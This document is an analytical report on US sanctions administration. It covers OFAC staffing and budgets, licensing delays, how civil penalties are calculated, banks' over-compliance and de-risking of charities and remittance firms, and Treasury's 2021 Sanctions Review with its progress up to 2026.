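Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, saying Commerce "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Treasury had its own list, but to use it, Treasury would have needed evidence that fitted one of its sanctions orders. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days. President Trump later backed Lutnick.

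Separate lists leave gaps even when the agencies agree. A New York bank may lawfully process a dollar payment from a company on the Entity List to a middleman, because the listing restricts only goods and technology. Commerce has closed part of the gap on its side by requiring licences for exports to people whom OFAC has blocked under certain programmes.

The agencies also hold different evidence. FinCEN has the banks' reports, while Commerce has licence applications and can consult American customs records. If a factory in Malaysia makes an American company's chip and a dealer ships it to Russia, the shipment never appears in those records. A bank in New York might have processed the payment, but an analyst would have to connect the bank's report with a shipment that Commerce does not know about.

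Even a decision that everyone supports can be delayed when more than one department must act on it. Bessent announced the two-month extension of the truce with China in late September 2026, but only Commerce could extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explained at the time that exporters could only assume Commerce would do so. Commerce filed the notice on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end.

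## Staffing, funding and running the sanctions office

OFAC has a fairly small staff. It had 204 people in October 2019, at the start of fiscal year 2020, and Mortlock and Zerden (2024), in *Sanctions have become a tool of first resort*, still put it at only a few hundred. TFI as a whole had roughly 1,000 employees in February 2026, according to Leonard, Bartenstein and colleagues (2026). Treasury's budget documents give about 700 for TFI, probably because they leave out FinCEN, which Congress funds separately. OFAC's few hundred is the right figure to compare with the staff of another country's sanctions office.

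### Money and posts

GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2020) gives figures for OFAC alone. Between fiscal 2014 and 2019, OFAC's budget rose from $29.7 million to $46.8 million, an increase of 58 percent after inflation. Its authorised posts rose by 86 between the start of fiscal 2014 and the start of fiscal 2020, from 173 to 259, but the number filled rose by only 41, from 163 to 204. OFAC gave most of the new posts to its Office of Global Targeting, which investigates possible targets.

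The figures for later years, which cover TFI without FinCEN, come from the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027.

| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Budget, $ million | New or modified sanctions programmes | Regulations published within four months | Designations released on time and without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
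| 2021 | 559 | 183 | 8 | 25% | 98% |
| 2022 | 594 | 204 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| 2023 | 590 | 239 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 2024 | 690 | 243 | 3 | 75% | 98% |
| 2025 | 708 | 246 | 4 | 75% | 99% |
| 2026 (enacted) | 709 | 254 | – | – | – |
| 2027 (requested) | 715 | 269 | – | – | – |

The increase of 100 staff in 2024 may be partly an accounting change. The table excludes people paid from Congress's emergency funding for Ukraine, and some of them may have moved to the ordinary budget that year.

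TFI spent $146.6 million on pay and benefits in fiscal 2025, or about $207,000 for each full-time post. Most of its other spending went on services from other federal agencies and outside advisers. The administration wants to raise TFI's appropriation by 6 percent in 2027 while cutting Treasury's domestic programmes by 12 percent, according to Treasury's *FY 2027 Treasury Executive Summary*. Most of the increase would pay for intelligence computer systems, and it would add only six posts.

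### Why posts stay empty

At the start of fiscal 2020, 21 percent of OFAC's posts were vacant, but the shortage was much worse in some jobs than in others.

| Job | Authorised posts | Vacant | Share vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions investigator | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| Licensing officer | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Enforcement officer | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Policy analyst | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Compliance officer | 14 | 6 | 43% |

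Treasury officials gave GAO three main reasons why hiring was difficult. Investigators need a top-secret clearance, and in February 2019 the government had a backlog of about 565,000 background investigations. Intelligence agencies compete for the same people and can hire them faster, because "direct-hire" authority lets them skip some of the usual competition between applicants. Banks and law firms also pay more than Treasury.

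Treasury was slow to respond. In August 2019 its officials said they were not seeking direct-hire authority for OFAC, but by December they had changed their minds. OFAC had also begun a study of its staffing needs, but the manager in charge left in October 2019 and the first recommendations were delayed by three months.

Those vacancy figures are several years old, but the problems behind them remain. In its request for 2027, the Treasury Department asked for two more security specialists and warned that new employees would otherwise wait longer to start. Banks also still recruit senior officials. In July 2026 Citi announced that Andrea Gacki, the head of FinCEN and a former director of OFAC, would become its global head of sanctions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gacki leaving FinCEN for private sector job* (2026). The government keeps some of the benefit of her experience, since banks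 carry out most sanctions and Citi will probably get better at it. But Treasury has to train a replacement, who may leave for the same reason.

Staff shortages at other agencies can also delay OFAC's work. The State Department's sanctions office, which OFAC consults on foreign policy, lost more than a third of its staff in fiscal 2019 and started the next year with over half of its 21 posts empty.

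### How much work there is

*The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that OFAC sanctioned over 1,300 people and entities in 2025. That was fewer than in any year from 2022 to 2024, when Russia dominated the work. Ending sanctions takes staff time too. When the United States lifted its broad sanctions on Syria in 2025, OFAC removed 518 parties from its list and had to use other powers to redesignate 139 people linked to the old regime.

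GAO points out that counting names is a poor way to measure this work. An investigator may spend months on someone OFAC never lists, and one large Russian company can raise more questions than fifty drug traffickers. Counting programmes is a poor measure too, because some of the 38 that Mortlock and Zerden identify involve very little activity.

OFAC also has to explain its rules. Its published answers to common questions are numbered past 1,260, though it has withdrawn some. OFAC told GAO that its answers on Venezuela took more work than usual because they were complex. A clear answer can save work later if it keeps hundreds of companies from sending in the same question.

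Treasury says the annual rate of new sanctions has risen by more than 1,000 percent since 2001. It said this while asking for money, and the 2001 rate was low, but even a much smaller rise would have outpaced the growth of OFAC's staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. John Hurley* (2025) that demand for sanctions had grown faster than resources.

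Better software could make up some of the difference. OFAC's case-management system, OASIS, is near the end of its life, and in April 2025 OFAC began developing a replacement, STARS, which is meant to handle classified and unclassified cases and automate parts of licensing and enforcement. OFAC expected to spend $9.8 million on its main computer systems in fiscal 2026, up from $3.9 million the year before, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments*. That is a small amount compared with the cost of staff. Treasury's plan for STARS runs over three years, so OFAC will have to keep using OASIS for some time.

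### Waiting for a licence

A company whose money is frozen, or a charity that wants to send equipment to a sanctioned country, may have to wait for OFAC to decide on a specific licence. Some applications are routine and quick while others take months, so an average waiting time is little help to an applicant. The number of applications more than six months old, broken down by programme, would be more useful.

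Congress requires OFAC to report every quarter on applications to export food, medicine and medical devices to certain countries, including how long it took to process them. In April 2018 Treasury's inspector general criticised OFAC for issuing these reports late. OFAC then published its two-year report for October 2014 to September 2016 in August 2019, and its quarterly reports for January to September 2018 in November 2019. Members of Congress who wanted to know whether medical suppliers were waiting too long had to rely on data more than a year old.

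OFAC's licensing officers may have a heavy caseload. If all 25 officers authorised in 2020 were in post and evenly shared the roughly 9,700 applications made each year to release blocked funds, each would have to decide almost 400 a year, or more than one every working day, as well as applications for other kinds of licence. OFAC may have more officers now, and many of the cases are probably simple.

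The campaign against Iran could both add to this workload and reduce it. Companies that relied on the suspended general licences must now stop the activities those licences covered or apply for individual ones. By 8 September the suspended licences included four for aviation, according to The Legal 500. OFAC's policy of refusing Iran applications by default makes many cases easier to decide and probably discourages people from applying, but officials still have to read each application closely enough to find the exceptions.

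### From a violation to a settlement

Suppose an American parts dealer discovers that a blocked person has owned one of its customers in Dubai for two years. If the dealer reports itself to OFAC, OFAC normally halves the starting point for any penalty. The dealer doesn't get this discount if the government has already found out, or if a bank has already blocked or rejected the payment and told OFAC. OFAC finds other cases through these bank reports, tips, and referrals from other agencies.

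An enforcement officer then usually sends the dealer a subpoena for contracts, emails and payment records. OFAC may also ask the dealer to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the legal time limit for bringing a case. Congress doubled that limit to ten years in 2024. If a company refuses to sign, it may look uncooperative, and OFAC may rush to act before the limit expires.

OFAC then decides whether there was a violation. Liability is strict, so ignorance is no defence, but OFAC considers what the dealer knew and how carefully it checked when deciding how to respond. OFAC can close the case, send a private cautionary letter, publish a finding of violation without a fine, seek a civil penalty or refer the case to the Justice Department.

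To seek a penalty, OFAC sends the company a notice proposing an amount, and the company can respond. Most companies settle at or before this stage. If a company doesn't settle, OFAC can impose the penalty itself, as it did with GVA Capital, and the company can challenge it in court.

### One penalty, worked out

Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC first calculates a "base penalty". Its size depends on whether the company reported itself and whether OFAC considers the case egregious, which usually means the conduct was wilful or reckless and seriously harmed the sanctions programme.

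Suppose the dealer took 25 payments of $80,000 each, $2 million in all. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for one violation of IEEPA was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Twice $80,000 is $160,000, so the maximum here is $377,700 per payment.

| | The dealer reports itself | OFAC finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of each payment: 25 × $40,000 = $1 million | A fixed amount for payments of this size: 25 × $100,000 = $2.5 million |
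| Egregious | Half the maximum: 25 × $188,850 = $4.7 million | The maximum: 25 × $377,700 = $9.4 million |

OFAC then adjusts the figure up or down. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, and 25 to 40 percent if a company that did not report itself cooperates substantially. If the dealer did not report itself but cooperated fully once caught, a 40 percent reduction would bring $2.5 million down to $1.5 million, which is still more than the $1 million starting figure if it had reported itself.

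The maximum penalty depends heavily on how the customer paid. If the $2 million had arrived in one payment, the maximum would have been $4 million instead of $9.4 million, though the blocked person would have received the same goods. Mortlock and Zerden criticise this method, citing as an extreme example the 2023 case against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange with a huge number of small trades. OFAC calculated a base penalty of over $592 billion and settled for about $969 million, less than 0.2 percent of that. A company can hardly predict from such a formula what it will pay, and OFAC decides most of the amount at its own discretion.

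Mortlock and Zerden also object that OFAC can treat very different roles alike. If a bank accidentally processes a payment for a blocked person, OFAC bases the bank's penalty on the same transaction value it would use for the person who sent the payment. They would prefer OFAC to look at the whole course of conduct and the harm it did.

### Whether a few large cases are enough

OFAC took 14 public enforcement actions in 2025, worth $266 million, according to Carey and colleagues. GVA Capital's penalty made up about four-fifths of the total, and the other 13 averaged less than $4 million. Several cases involved private equity firms, property companies and lawyers who kept managing Russian oligarchs' assets. In February 2026 a Florida sports school agreed to pay $1.7 million for accepting tuition payments from people linked to a Mexican cartel.

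The office used to bring many more cases. In 2003 it took 153 actions against companies, with an average penalty of $22,858. In 2018 it took only 7, with an average of $8.2 million, according to the political scientist Bryan Early's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (CNAS, 2019). Total penalties rose from about $3.5 million to $58 million over the same period. A 2007 law had made much larger penalties possible.

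Early calls the newer approach "whale-hunting" and thinks it suits OFAC. It is a sensible plan for an office with 18 enforcement posts, because a huge penalty makes other companies invest in compliance and raises the value of the discount for self-reporting. Companies then tell OFAC about violations it would never have found, which leaves its officers free to pursue deliberate ones.

The plan also depends on companies believing that OFAC might catch them. A global bank has examiners in its offices and files thousands of reports, so it has good reason to worry. A small exporter that hears of about 14 cases a year may decide that the risk is negligible. The case against the school could help, because it showed that OFAC also looks beyond banks. But nobody knows how many violations go undetected, so the penalty figures cannot show whether deterrence is working. A fall in cases could mean that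 companies are committing fewer violations or that OFAC is short of officers.

Mortlock and Zerden think staffing is a large part of the problem. OFAC took 17 public actions in 2023, often years after the violations. Its enforcement officers are not required to have legal training, and Treasury's lawyers often join a case too late to review the subpoenas. Drawing on the experience of people who represent companies, Mortlock and Zerden say OFAC uses subpoenas haphazardly and sets different terms for tolling agreements from case to case. Some companies cannot tell whether they are suspects or witnesses.

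Both advise companies on sanctions, so they have an interest in making OFAC more predictable. But their complaint is plausible, and it matters more when cases are few, because companies learn the rules partly from what OFAC has punished. One of their proposals, which would require few resources, is for OFAC to publish its cautionary letters with the names removed so that companies can see which mistakes it forgives.

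### Departures in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Treasury's deputy inspector general warned that retirements and deferred resignations, in which employees agree to leave at a later date, had created a "significant human capital gap" across the department. *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of the Treasury* (Sciurba, 2025) adds that hiring restrictions and possible layoffs made this worse, although some national security and law enforcement jobs were exempt. The memorandum does not give separate figures for OFAC or TFI.

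TFI's staff figures look better. It had 708 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025, 18 more than the year before. That was 16 fewer than planned in the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2026, but the shortfall was in posts funded by reimbursements from outside TFI's own appropriation. These figures may not show recent losses, because a full-time equivalent measures hours over a whole year. Someone who left on the last day of September 2025 counts in full for fiscal 2025, and the figure for 2026 is a budget, not a headcount. A new recruit also counts the same as an investigator with fifteen years' experience.

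The leadership changed faster. On 23 July 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm John Hurley, a former hedge fund manager, as under secretary in charge of TFI, ABA Banking Journal reported. Less than seven months later, Leonard and colleagues wrote that he was about to leave after friction with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over sanctions tactics and targets. Some of the president's advisers had wanted to use sanctions against political opponents, including foreign judicial officials and international institutions, and some career staff were uneasy.

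The Washington Post gave a different reason, according to Newsmax's *Treasury Official Resigns Over Minn. Fraud Crackdown* (2026). The Post reported that Hurley objected to closer monitoring of overseas payments from the Minneapolis area, part of a crackdown on fraud in the Somali community there. Hurley denied this and said he supported the policy. An administration official told Leonard and colleagues that Hurley and Bessent still worked well together and that Hurley was discussing an ambassadorship. Both accounts of a dispute rest on unnamed sources and could be partly true. Both also say that some staff worried about political use of Treasury's powers.

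By late April 2026 Gene Lange was "performing the duties of" under secretary (Edwards, 2026, *Treasury Announces 19 Senior Appointments Across Policy, Operations Offices*), meaning that he was filling in without Senate confirmation to the post. The deputy secretary's job was also filled temporarily, and the Senate Finance Committee scheduled a 16 July hearing on a nominee to fill it permanently (*Crapo Announces Treasury Nominations Hearing*, 2026). Two weeks after the hearing date, news came that Gacki was leaving FinCEN, and Treasury named Jenna Casanova as acting director. Operation Economic Outcast began less than a month later.

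Career staff can keep adding names to sanctions lists and answering applications without a permanent under secretary. Persuading foreign banks is harder without one, because bankers will want to know whether an official's promise or threat will still hold next year. Levey had several years to build relationships with those banks, while Hurley had only a few months.

### Which work slips first

Treasury's performance figures suggest that it puts designations first. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it released all of them on time and without errors, but it published none of the regulations for new programmes within four months. "On time" is a weak test for designations, since Treasury largely chooses when to announce them, but the gap still fits the vacancies of 2020, when licensing and compliance were the most short-staffed of the jobs that GAO listed. A president or secretary notices a late announcement,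 while late regulations and licences mostly hurt banks and applicants, who have to work with vague rules or wait for their money.

Outsiders can look for signs of a staff shortage at OFAC in public records. The Federal Register shows how long OFAC takes to turn an executive order into regulations. The dates on its quarterly licensing reports show whether it is keeping up with duties set by Congress. Published settlements include the dates of the violations, which show whether the gap between violation and penalty is growing. A hard case or a policy dispute can also cause any one of these delays, but it would be difficult to explain all three getting worse at once without a staff shortage.

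Poorly checked designations are harder to spot. OFAC can meet its target for announcements by reviewing each evidentiary memorandum less thoroughly, and outsiders may find out only when someone sues or an auditor reads the file. The inspector general's report on missing signatures in the Russia programme came out in 2024, about six years after the decisions it examined.

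## Managing banks that go further than the law requires

OFAC has only a few hundred staff, so it relies on banks to stop prohibited payments. Many banks also refuse lawful business because it might carry sanctions risk, which is called over-compliance. A bank might drop every service to a Russian bank when the law bars only correspondent accounts, or close a company's account because one of its directors is on the SDN List. Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, also uses the term for a European bank that follows American sanctions when no law requires it to. Washington wants some over-compliance, since secondary sanctions exist to make foreigners obey rules that do not otherwise bind them, but it does not want banks to refuse payments for food and medicine that OFAC has licensed.

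### A $40 fee against a $1 million penalty

Suppose a bank handles 2,000 payments a year for charities working in Syria. The numbers here are invented. The payments average $50,000, and the bank earns $40 on each and spends $25 checking it, which leaves $30,000 a year. If a payment reaches a sanctioned person and the authorities find out, the bank expects to pay $1 million in penalties and legal fees.

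The bank's compliance staff think that 1 payment in 100,000 will end this way. Over 2,000 payments, that is a 2 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, or an average cost of $20,000, so the business still makes $10,000. Then OFAC fines a competitor, and the staff raise their estimate to 1 in 50,000. The average cost doubles to $40,000, and the business now loses $10,000 a year. The bank closes the charities' accounts, and the charities have to find another route for $100 million a year in aid.

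| What the bank believes | Fees | Checks | Average penalty cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 payment in 100,000 leads to a penalty | $80,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| 1 in 50,000, after a competitor's fine | $80,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | –$10,000 |
| 1 in 200,000, after OFAC issues a general licence | $80,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | +$20,000 |
| 1 in 200,000, but an examiner wants $15 more checking per payment | $80,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | –$10,000 |

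Nobody at the bank can know whether the chance of a penalty is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 50,000. Its own records don't help, because it would expect a penalty only once every 50 years at the first rate and once every 25 years at the second. Verdier argues that banks therefore apply a rough guess to a whole category, such as everyone who sends money to a certain country. A bank may pay lawyers to study a large oil contract, but it won't do so for a $50,000 payment for tents.

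Banks also have reasons to overestimate what the law requires. The Commerce Department penalised FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods, and a federal appeals court accepted that the company could be liable without knowing what was inside. Some foreign banks that removed Iranian names from payment messages paid large fines, even though they said they had already checked the payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays in New York. A bank that stays only just within the law can therefore look as if it is evading sanctions. A bank may also drop a Russian customer it can legally serve today because OFAC could add that customer to its sanctions list next month.

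### Pressure that nobody in government ordered

If OFAC lists one bank and other banks respond by avoiding ten more, eleven banks are affected, but OFAC has had to prove a case against only one. Something like this happened to Russia after 2022. Verdier cites a list of over 1,200 companies that left the country, many of which could legally have stayed. Some came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The list overstates the effect of sanctions, though, because many companies left to protect their reputations and might have left even without sanctions.

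The government doesn't choose which banks go further than the law requires. Smith and Poplin's *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"* (2023) says the US government did not foresee how cautious companies would become, and that the results conflicted with its own foreign policy goals. Officials were reportedly surprised by how fast companies left Russia and by the effect on energy and food markets.

Getting banks to return is even harder. OFAC can license a payment but can't make a bank process it. Some big European banks stayed out of Iran after 2015 even though the Secretary of State had asked them to consider going back.

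### The retreat of correspondent banks

The longest data series on banks cutting ties comes from SWIFT messages. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a Bank for International Settlements study, used data from 2011 to 2018 to count the banks that had sent or received payment messages in each corridor, meaning each pair of countries. A bank that works in several corridors is counted several times, so the figures measure connections between countries, not the number of banks in business.

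ABA Banking Journal reported in 2018 that the number of active correspondents fell 15.5 percent between 2011 and the end of 2017, including 23 percent for dollar payments and 20.8 percent for euro payments. The total value of payments kept rising, so most money still got through, though some probably took longer routes. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* puts the loss at about a quarter by 2022 and says the decline has since slowed. It describes the concentration of dollar business in fewer banks as a more serious problem now than the decline.

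Sanctions probably explain only part of this. If fear of American penalties were the main cause, dollar connections should have fallen much more than euro ones, but the difference was small. Latin America lost the largest share of its correspondents, according to Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking*, although most of its countries were not under sanctions. Banks surveyed by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, cited profitability, costs and changes in business strategy as reasons for ending relationships, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *International perspectives on de-risking*. A small foreign bank that sends few payments may not bring in enough fees to cover the cost of checking it, even if nobody in its country is on a sanctions list.

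Money-laundering rules add to that cost, and they apply whether or not a sanctioned person is involved. An OFAC licence removes only the sanctions risk, so a bank with a valid licence for a charity's payment to Yemen can still face an examiner who asks where the charity got its money.

### Somalia, Afghanistan and Syria

Somalia shows how these causes combine. It has no ordinary banking links with most of the world, and families there depend on money that relatives abroad send through small transfer firms, which need bank accounts to operate. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, which won a temporary court order and then settled for extra time to find another bank. In 2014 a federal regulator ordered Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the transfers from the United States to Somalia,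 to improve its controls against money laundering. The bank closed the transfer firms' accounts in February 2015.

The United States had no embargo on Somalia, although it had sanctioned the militant group al-Shabaab. The closures therefore look more like a response to money-laundering rules and thin profits than to sanctions. Remittances do not seem to have collapsed, partly because firms found other routes, including carrying cash, which investigators find much harder to trace than bank transfers.

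In Afghanistan sanctions mattered more. The Taliban were already under sanctions when they took over the government in August 2021. OFAC licensed humanitarian work that September, and in December the UN Security Council exempted aid from its own sanctions on the Taliban. Yet in January 2022 the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), a large aid organisation, found that no route for moving aid money was safe, cheap and large enough, according to Salam Watandar's *Inability to transfer aid funding puts millions at risk* (2022). Banks' caution was only part of the problem, because the Afghan central bank had stopped performing some of its key functions, so it was also hard to move money within the country.

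Charities had trouble getting money into Syria for years. Edwards's *Derisking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that in 2015 one charity could not pay for fuel to power a hospital because its transfer took too long. War had also closed most banks in northern Syria, so money-transfer firms were often the only way to receive funds there. According to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations on strengthening national tri-sector groups*, limited knowledge among charities, local banks and regulators slows transfers to places under sanctions, and a charity may have to approach several government agencies in the right order.

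The more banks a payment passes through, the more likely it is to be refused. If a payment must pass through three banks and each accepts nine in ten, only about 73 in 100 arrive. The charity usually knows only its own bank and has nobody to talk to at the others. One American non-profit switched to a regional bank and still could not send dollars, because a bank in New York kept returning the payments.

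### Licences, letters and Resolution 2664

On 9 December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes to none, with one abstention. The *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme, explains that states must now exempt payments, goods and services for humanitarian aid and basic human needs from the UN's asset freezes. The exemption initially applied to the sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State for only two years, but the Council made that part indefinite in December 2024, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

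The resolution covers only UN sanctions, so OFAC amended its own rules eleven days after the vote. It issued general licences for humanitarian work across its programmes and told banks they could rely on the information they ordinarily collect, unless they knew or had reason to know that a payment fell outside the licence. This reduces both what banks spend on checking payments and their risk of a penalty. The EU and the United Kingdom also added exemptions to some of their own sanctions.

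Some evidence suggests that this helped. A bank that had been holding a charity's payments for Yemen released them after the charity showed the bank's compliance chief the resolution and the licences, according to *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The NRC saw a 40 percent fall in de-risking by banks in the months after the vote. CSIS treats this as a direct result of the resolution, but the NRC's own statement, *One year on* (Waszink 2023), says the resolution was not the only cause. The statement does not explain how the NRC measured the fall.

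The improvement did not last. CSIS also reports that by November 2023, after new outbreaks of conflict, the NRC was seeing a 300 percent increase in de-risking. Banks' view of the risk had changed, though the exemptions had not. Part of the rise probably concerned Gaza, where the resolution was of limited use because the UN had never sanctioned Hamas. The NRC's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels* (June 2025) still described de-risking as an increasingly prominent problem.

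An agency can also send a bank a comfort letter, which assures it that the agency will not object to a particular transaction. In 2023 JPMorgan processed some payments for the sanctioned Russian Agricultural Bank after assurances from US officials, who wanted to keep food exports moving. JPMorgan stopped that August, soon after Russia left the deal that had protected Ukrainian grain shipments. A letter can settle a bank's doubts about a valuable transaction, but it may not bind prosecutors or other regulators. Officials also have to write one for each case, which would be a poor use of OFAC's time for thousands of small aid payments.

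### Treasury's 2023 strategy

For years Treasury left de-risking to banks and their customers, and its officials sometimes doubted that there was a trend, according to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*. In 2020 Congress ordered Treasury to produce a strategy. The strategy, published in April 2023 after consultations with more than three dozen organisations, named three kinds of customers at particular risk: smaller money-transfer firms, non-profits working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with few correspondent transactions.

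US Treasury (2023) said that profitability was the main reason banks dropped customers. The law firm Davis Polk objected that Treasury had not fully acknowledged how much compliance costs had risen. The disagreement is partly about words, since the bank in the example above closes the accounts because they lose money, but they lose money because of checks and possible penalties. Treasury's explanation is still useful where fees are so low that even a little checking would wipe out the profit.

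According to Family Wealth Report, the strategy recommended training bank examiners to consider the effects of de-risking and studying how much notice banks give before closing accounts. It did not propose requiring banks to keep customers, and Treasury said it had limited authority over their business decisions. Bank examinations are mainly the job of the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, and OFAC does not run them. A sanctions office that wanted to change banks' behaviour would need those regulators to give banks the same advice it does.

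Evidence suggests that licences and guidance often do not improve non-profits' access to banking. Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* describes a survey in late 2025 of 20 non-profits and 11 banks and funders. Three-quarters of the non-profits had suffered delayed or rejected transfers since 2016. Three of the 20 said that the 2022 licences and later guidance had improved their access, seven had noticed no change and ten were unsure. Eight of the banks and funders said that agencies rarely gave them clear guidance on non-profits. One complained that examiners questioned the source of a charity's money even when most of it came from the US government.

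The survey is far too small to give reliable percentages, and five of the 11 respondents in the second group were foundations or other funders rather than banks. The network campaigns for charities, and organisations with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But the comment about examiners fits the last row of the table, where a licence lowers the risk of a penalty and extra checking costs more than the bank gains.

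### Useful pressure or uncontrolled harm

Verdier defends some vagueness in the rules. Iran and Russia employ people to find gaps in sanctions, and a precise list of what banks may do would help them. OFAC would also need more staff to write and update it. Banks can still ask for advice about valuable business, so he thinks officials may reasonably accept the loss of smaller deals. He adds that sanctions on an economy are meant to hurt many people who did nothing wrong, so it is hard to say that a bank has gone too far when it avoids a Russian company that is not on the sanctions list. Blocking an innocent customer under money-laundering rules, by contrast, does nothing to stop crime.

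There is fairly good evidence that over-compliance adds pressure. Banks left Iran after 2006 while much of their business there was still legal, and Russian companies in which sanctioned firms held only minority stakes suffered about as much as companies that sanctioned firms controlled. It is much less clear whether that pressure changed either government's policy.

CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much* reports that Treasury itself worries that banks go too far. The UN's expert on unilateral sanctions appealed to banks in 2022 to stop over-complying, but she considers most such sanctions illegal, so she would also object to much of what the law requires. The aid cases are a stronger objection. Merrick's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (2025) reports that 42 percent of the Muslim-led charities in one study had lost banking services completely,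 and that late salaries had sometimes led to violent threats. Three of the non-profits in the 2025 survey had moved to informal channels or carried cash. Investigators lose track of that money, so refusing the payments can weaken the sanctions.

The argument that banks' extra caution adds useful pressure is therefore reasonable for ordinary trade with a sanctioned economy but weak for aid and family remittances. A government cannot easily discourage the trade while protecting the aid and remittances, because the same compliance staff decide on both. Verdier suggests that it might have to subsidise the checks on humanitarian payments. The bank in the example, which lost $10,000 a year on 2,000 payments, would break even with a subsidy of $5 per payment, but only if it trusted its estimate of the risk. A bank that feared losing its account in New York would want far more.

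## Deciding when sanctions are overused

When OFAC adds a name to its list, others bear the cost of every check and refused payment, so officials can easily overlook that cost. The number of parties under OFAC sanctions grew about tenfold, from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021), which takes the counts from a Treasury review published that October. The number of statutes and executive orders behind the sanctions rose from 69 to 176.

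### The 2021 review and its policy test

Janet Yellen promised the review at her confirmation hearing as Treasury Secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, led it. U.S. Treasury's *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) made five recommendations: tie sanctions to a clear policy objective, coordinate them with allies, limit unintended harm, make them easier to understand, enforce and adapt, and invest in staff and technology. It also proposed a test for new sanctions, under which officials would ask whether an action:

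- supports a clear objective within a broader government strategy
- is the right tool, judging by economic analysis, technical expertise and intelligence
- takes account of the likely effects on the target, the US economy, allies and third parties, and limits the unintended ones
- comes with a plan for working with allies
- is easy to understand, enforce and, where possible, reverse.

These questions are sensible, but an official could answer all of them badly and still go ahead. The review did not apply them to any of OFAC's 37 programmes. An earlier draft went further, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in Drezner's *The Washington Post's Big Take on Economic Sanctions*. In that draft, which was about 40 pages long, five Treasury employees proposed a central coordinator for sanctions. Their superiors removed the coordinator and other key parts, and the published version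 was eight pages long. The Post's sources were anonymous, and some blamed the cuts on disagreements with the State Department.

### What Treasury had done by 2026

Treasury has made little visible progress on linking sanctions to objectives. In 2025 it agreed to GAO's recommendation to set measurable targets for its Russia programme, which lacked them, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in June 2026. At a hearing in April 2026, Warren Davidson, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on illicit finance, complained that officials often use sanctions "without a coherent strategy or a clear theory of success" (Payment Expert, *Sanctions scrutiny grows as US lawmakers warn of payment system shift*, 2026). He also called for a single body to coordinate sanctions, according to Legis1 (2026). Treasury staff had suggested something similar five years earlier.

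The United States coordinated closely with its allies after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but that coordination has since weakened. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a conference in Paris that the United States too often seemed to be alone in its resolve against terrorist finance. The day before, the United States had issued its third waiver for sales of some Russian seaborne oil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Tells Allies 'No Room for Excuses' on Iran Sanctions* (2026). Bessent was asking Europeans for more help with Iran while the United States eased pressure on Russia, the country that worried them most.

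Treasury's main step to limit harm was issuing a set of humanitarian licences in December 2022. But in its 2026 campaign against Iran, it suspended licences for family remittances, academic and sports exchanges, conference services and some education abroad, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026).

Treasury has made the most progress on clarifying its rules. It opened the delisting portal in June 2026, and in September it combined its penalty rules into one set of regulations and deleted more than 100 duplicate subparts elsewhere, according to The National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026). On the remaining recommendation, investment, it has added some staff and is still replacing its case-management system.

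### Too many names to maintain

The simplest complaint from people who say the United States overuses sanctions is that its lists are too long to keep accurate. At the April hearing, Jonathan Burke, Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing, accepted much of this complaint, saying that screening against large lists produces many false matches and diverts resources from greater threats. By July 2026 the lists had more than 17,000 entries, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*. They still included 33 Iraq-related entities that OFAC had first listed in 1991 or 1992, although Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003.

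But a long list can also mean that investigators are keeping up. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 OFAC listed 41 entities it accused of managing offshore companies for Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate allegedly behind online scam centres. Without those names, a bank would have had trouble finding the companies. A better measure of overuse would be the share of entries that are out of date or that a bank cannot match to a real person.

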